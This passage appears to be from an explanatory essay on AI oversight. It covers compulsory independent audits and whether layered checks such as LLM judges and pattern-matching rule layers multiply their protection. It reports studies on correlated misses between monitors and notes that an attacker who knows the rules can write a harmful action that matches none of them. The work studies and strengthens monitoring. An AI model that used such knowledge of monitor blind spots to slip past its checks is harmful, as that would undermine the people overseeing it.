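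Nobody has published a measurement of whether any of these arrangements reduces harm, and most are too new to have been measured. The companies could start by publishing how many problems the evaluators found, how many the companies fixed and how many came back. To estimate the effect on harm, a company could choose at random which internal projects the evaluators examine first, then compare later incidents in those projects with incidents in the rest, though it might have too few projects to detect anything but a large effect.

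### Should independent audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Volkswagen, for example, would not have invited anyone to test its cars on the road. A company that assesses itself can also miss its own faults, as Knight Capital did when its self-assessment concluded that it complied with the rules. And a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

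The New York law was also compulsory, so the effect of requiring audits depends heavily on the details. The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where the law already required some plants to hire a pollution auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of plants. Those plants got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors re-measured some of the results.

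Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of software. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether independent payment would have worked without the re-measurement.

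Critics worry that weak audits make people trust a system more than they should. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have a serious fault, and an audit identifies 10 of them, which their owners withdraw. If customers then use each remaining system twice as much because it passed, the 10 faulty ones still in use do as much harm as the original 20 did. A stricter audit would help only if auditors know what to look for.

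Outside audits of advanced AI often don't change the systems they examine. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might undermine human control. Gujarat's inspectors could remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but an AI company's auditor has no such limit, and under the accord the companies will write their own minimum standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute, which would at least give auditors something definite to check.

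Cotra worries that nobody can develop good standards while the evidence depends on private judgement. That is a reason to publish more of what evaluators see, but companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. If so, publishing everything could make one risk easier to check but increase another. An evaluator employed by a government could see the evidence without publishing it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

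## Do several layers of checking multiply their protection?

Most organisations combine audits with tests, run-time checks and monitoring, a strategy called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains its appeal for AI safety: no single technique is safe enough, but combining several could make failure much less likely. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful cases would together miss 1% only if their failures were independent.

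Several layers of checking multiply their protection only if their misses are independent, so that a case which gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

### Easy cases and hard cases

If the two checks have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share of harmful cases that both miss is

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the checks tend to miss the same cases, negative if they tend to miss different ones, and zero if their misses are independent. It equals *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)], where *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of *m*₁ and *m*₂, so if two checks each miss 10% of cases, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

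Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy and each check misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 91%. Suppose also that the misses are independent among the easy cases and among the hard ones. Out of 10,000 harmful cases, the checks would miss these numbers on average:

| | Cases | Missed by each check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 90 | 0.9 |
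| Hard | 1,000 | 910 | 828 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 829 (8.3%) |

The second check therefore reduces misses by 17%, not 90%. Of the 1,000 cases that get past the first check, 910 are hard, and the second check misses most of those too. A third check of the same kind would lower the share of cases that every check misses only to 7.5%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's (1986) experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It examined having separately written versions of a program vote, an approach Butler and Finelli later questioned.

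Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's.

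Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared 0.3 failures on average.

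About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, to test whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification.

The experiment covered one small program written by students, though the most experienced programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority voting still helped, with groups of three programs about ten times as reliable on average as single programs. It also describes an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures.

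Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. The most common shared mistake, which appeared in all three programming languages, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

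*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found the same pattern when 12 language models solved 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

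### Checks that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They defined *θ*(*x*) as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

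E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the result of simple multiplication. The variance of *θ* is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely. In the example of easy and hard cases, *θ* is 0.01 or 0.91, with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.073, which accounts for the whole gap between 1% and 8.3%.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, *θ*₁ or *θ*₂, and the chance that both fail becomes E[*θ*₁]E[*θ*₂] + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). The covariance can be negative if one method tends to succeed on the cases where the other tends to fail. In the table, the first check is the same as before, and every possible second check also misses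 10% overall.

| Second check | Misses among easy cases | Misses among hard cases | Missed by both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same cases hard | 1% | 91% | 8.3% |
| Finds all cases equally hard | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Is best at the hard cases | 11% | 1% | 0.19% |

Two checks can therefore do better than multiplication predicts, but this seems to be rare. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 1986 experiment. They found a negative correlation in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

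A second check with different weaknesses also has to be reasonably good. If it missed 90% of harmful cases, completely independently of the first, the two together would miss 9%. That is slightly worse than the 8.3% missed when the second check has the same weaknesses as the first.

### Language models that check language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, or ask several to vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

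Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, *φ*, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*].

The panel's nine models made correlated errors (*φ* = 0.39), so together they were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. People disagree about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be differences of opinion. But a test of the models' judgement on a different kind of task also gave about two independent votes.

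*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the most relevant study for run-time checks. It used 560 harmful actions by AI agents to test both language models that judge each action and a layer of 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of checks | Individual miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
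| Rules and one Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

This fits Littlewood and Miller's theory, since pattern-matching rules and language models probably tend to misjudge different actions. A check's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much protection it would add. Extra rules for cloud computing lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught nothing that any group of three models had missed.

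The result for the rules is encouraging but uncertain. It is based on only seven joint misses, so the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rule layer missed 53% of a set of cases from areas the rules weren't written for. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt. Someone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them, leaving only the model to stop it.

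Choosing models from different families reduces their shared errors only slightly, if at all. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share didn't fall. About half of the joint errors would be expected by chance from the two models' error rates, even if their errors were uncorrelated.

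Better models also tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that mistakes grow more similar as capability rises, even between models from different developers. More accurate checkers can still be worth having. If two checkers' miss rates fall from 20% to 10% while the correlation between their misses doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of errors that both miss falls from 8.8% to 6.4%.

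### Where shared misses come from

A mistaken or ambiguous specification can mislead everyone who works from it. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the specification was unclear about how to measure an angle, so some programs failed in borderline cases. Using separate teams doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against using several versions of the flight software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and systems engineers that help find mistakes in the requirements.

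Language models share much of their training data, so they may learn the same misconceptions. But when models make the same mistakes, it is hard to tell whether this is the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge were wrong in the same cases. Shared training could explain that, but so could reading instructions too literally or disagreement among the people who set the correct answers.

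Checks can also share a sensor or a source of data. If two checks use the same camera and 2% of pedestrians don't show up in its images, together they will miss at least 2% of pedestrians, however good their software is. At Citigroup, missing market data made two of the warnings about the $444 billion order less useful.

A team that hasn't thought of a danger will probably leave it out of both its tests and its run-time rules. Two checks that start out different can also become more alike if the team fixes both using the same test cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions.

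### Measuring the overlap

An operator can measure how much its checks overlap by running them on the same known failures.

1. Collect cases that are known to be harmful, from incidents, complaints and deliberate attacks. Cases taken only from one check's log of blocked actions would make that check look perfect.
2. Run every check on every case. In normal use, the first check to block an action may hide it from the others.
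3. Count the cases that each check misses and those that all of them miss, and compare the joint miss rate with the product of the individual rates.

In Yang's study, each of the two Claude models missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, and 29 actions got past both. An action that got past one model therefore had a 49% chance of getting past the other, compared with 10.5% for all harmful actions.

Measuring how often two checks miss the same case requires a large set of cases. If each check misses 10% of cases and the two are independent, both will miss the same case once in 100 on average. Even with no shared misses in 100 cases, the true rate of shared misses could still be 3%.

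Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, each model's answers are consistent and the test misses the shared error, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

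### What people do with the warnings

Adding layers usually adds false alarms, because any layer can raise an alert. Two checks that each flag 1% of harmless actions could together flag up to 2%. People who see many alerts may respond to them less and less, which is called alert fatigue.

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of software that warns doctors about allergies when they prescribe a drug, cites a study of two large medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share they accepted therefore fell by about a quarter. Alert fatigue is a plausible cause, but a rise in irrelevant alerts would have had the same effect, and according to the review, the alerts were not specific enough.

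Overriding an alert also doesn't always mean ignoring it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. If they did, many of the overridden alerts were useful.

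When a person can override a check, harm gets through if either the check or the person fails, so the person does not count as an extra layer in the joint-miss formula. One of the models in Yang's study referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer stops all 47 and 9.8% if the reviewer approves them all. A reviewer can also cause a failure when the software is right, as the remote worker did in the January school-bus case.

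People may also take less care once they have a safeguard. Knight and Leveson noted proposals to accept less reliable versions of a program because voting among the versions would make up for it, including a suggestion to buy software by mail order from hobbyists. These were only proposals, and there seem to be no direct measurements of whether developers become less careful. But if two checks miss mostly the same cases, even a small loss of care could cancel the benefit of adding the second. In the example of easy and hard cases, the second check lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8.3%. If developers relied on it and let 21% more harmful actions reach the checks, as much harm would get through as before. If the checks were independent, ten times as many harmful actions would have to reach them to cancel the benefit.
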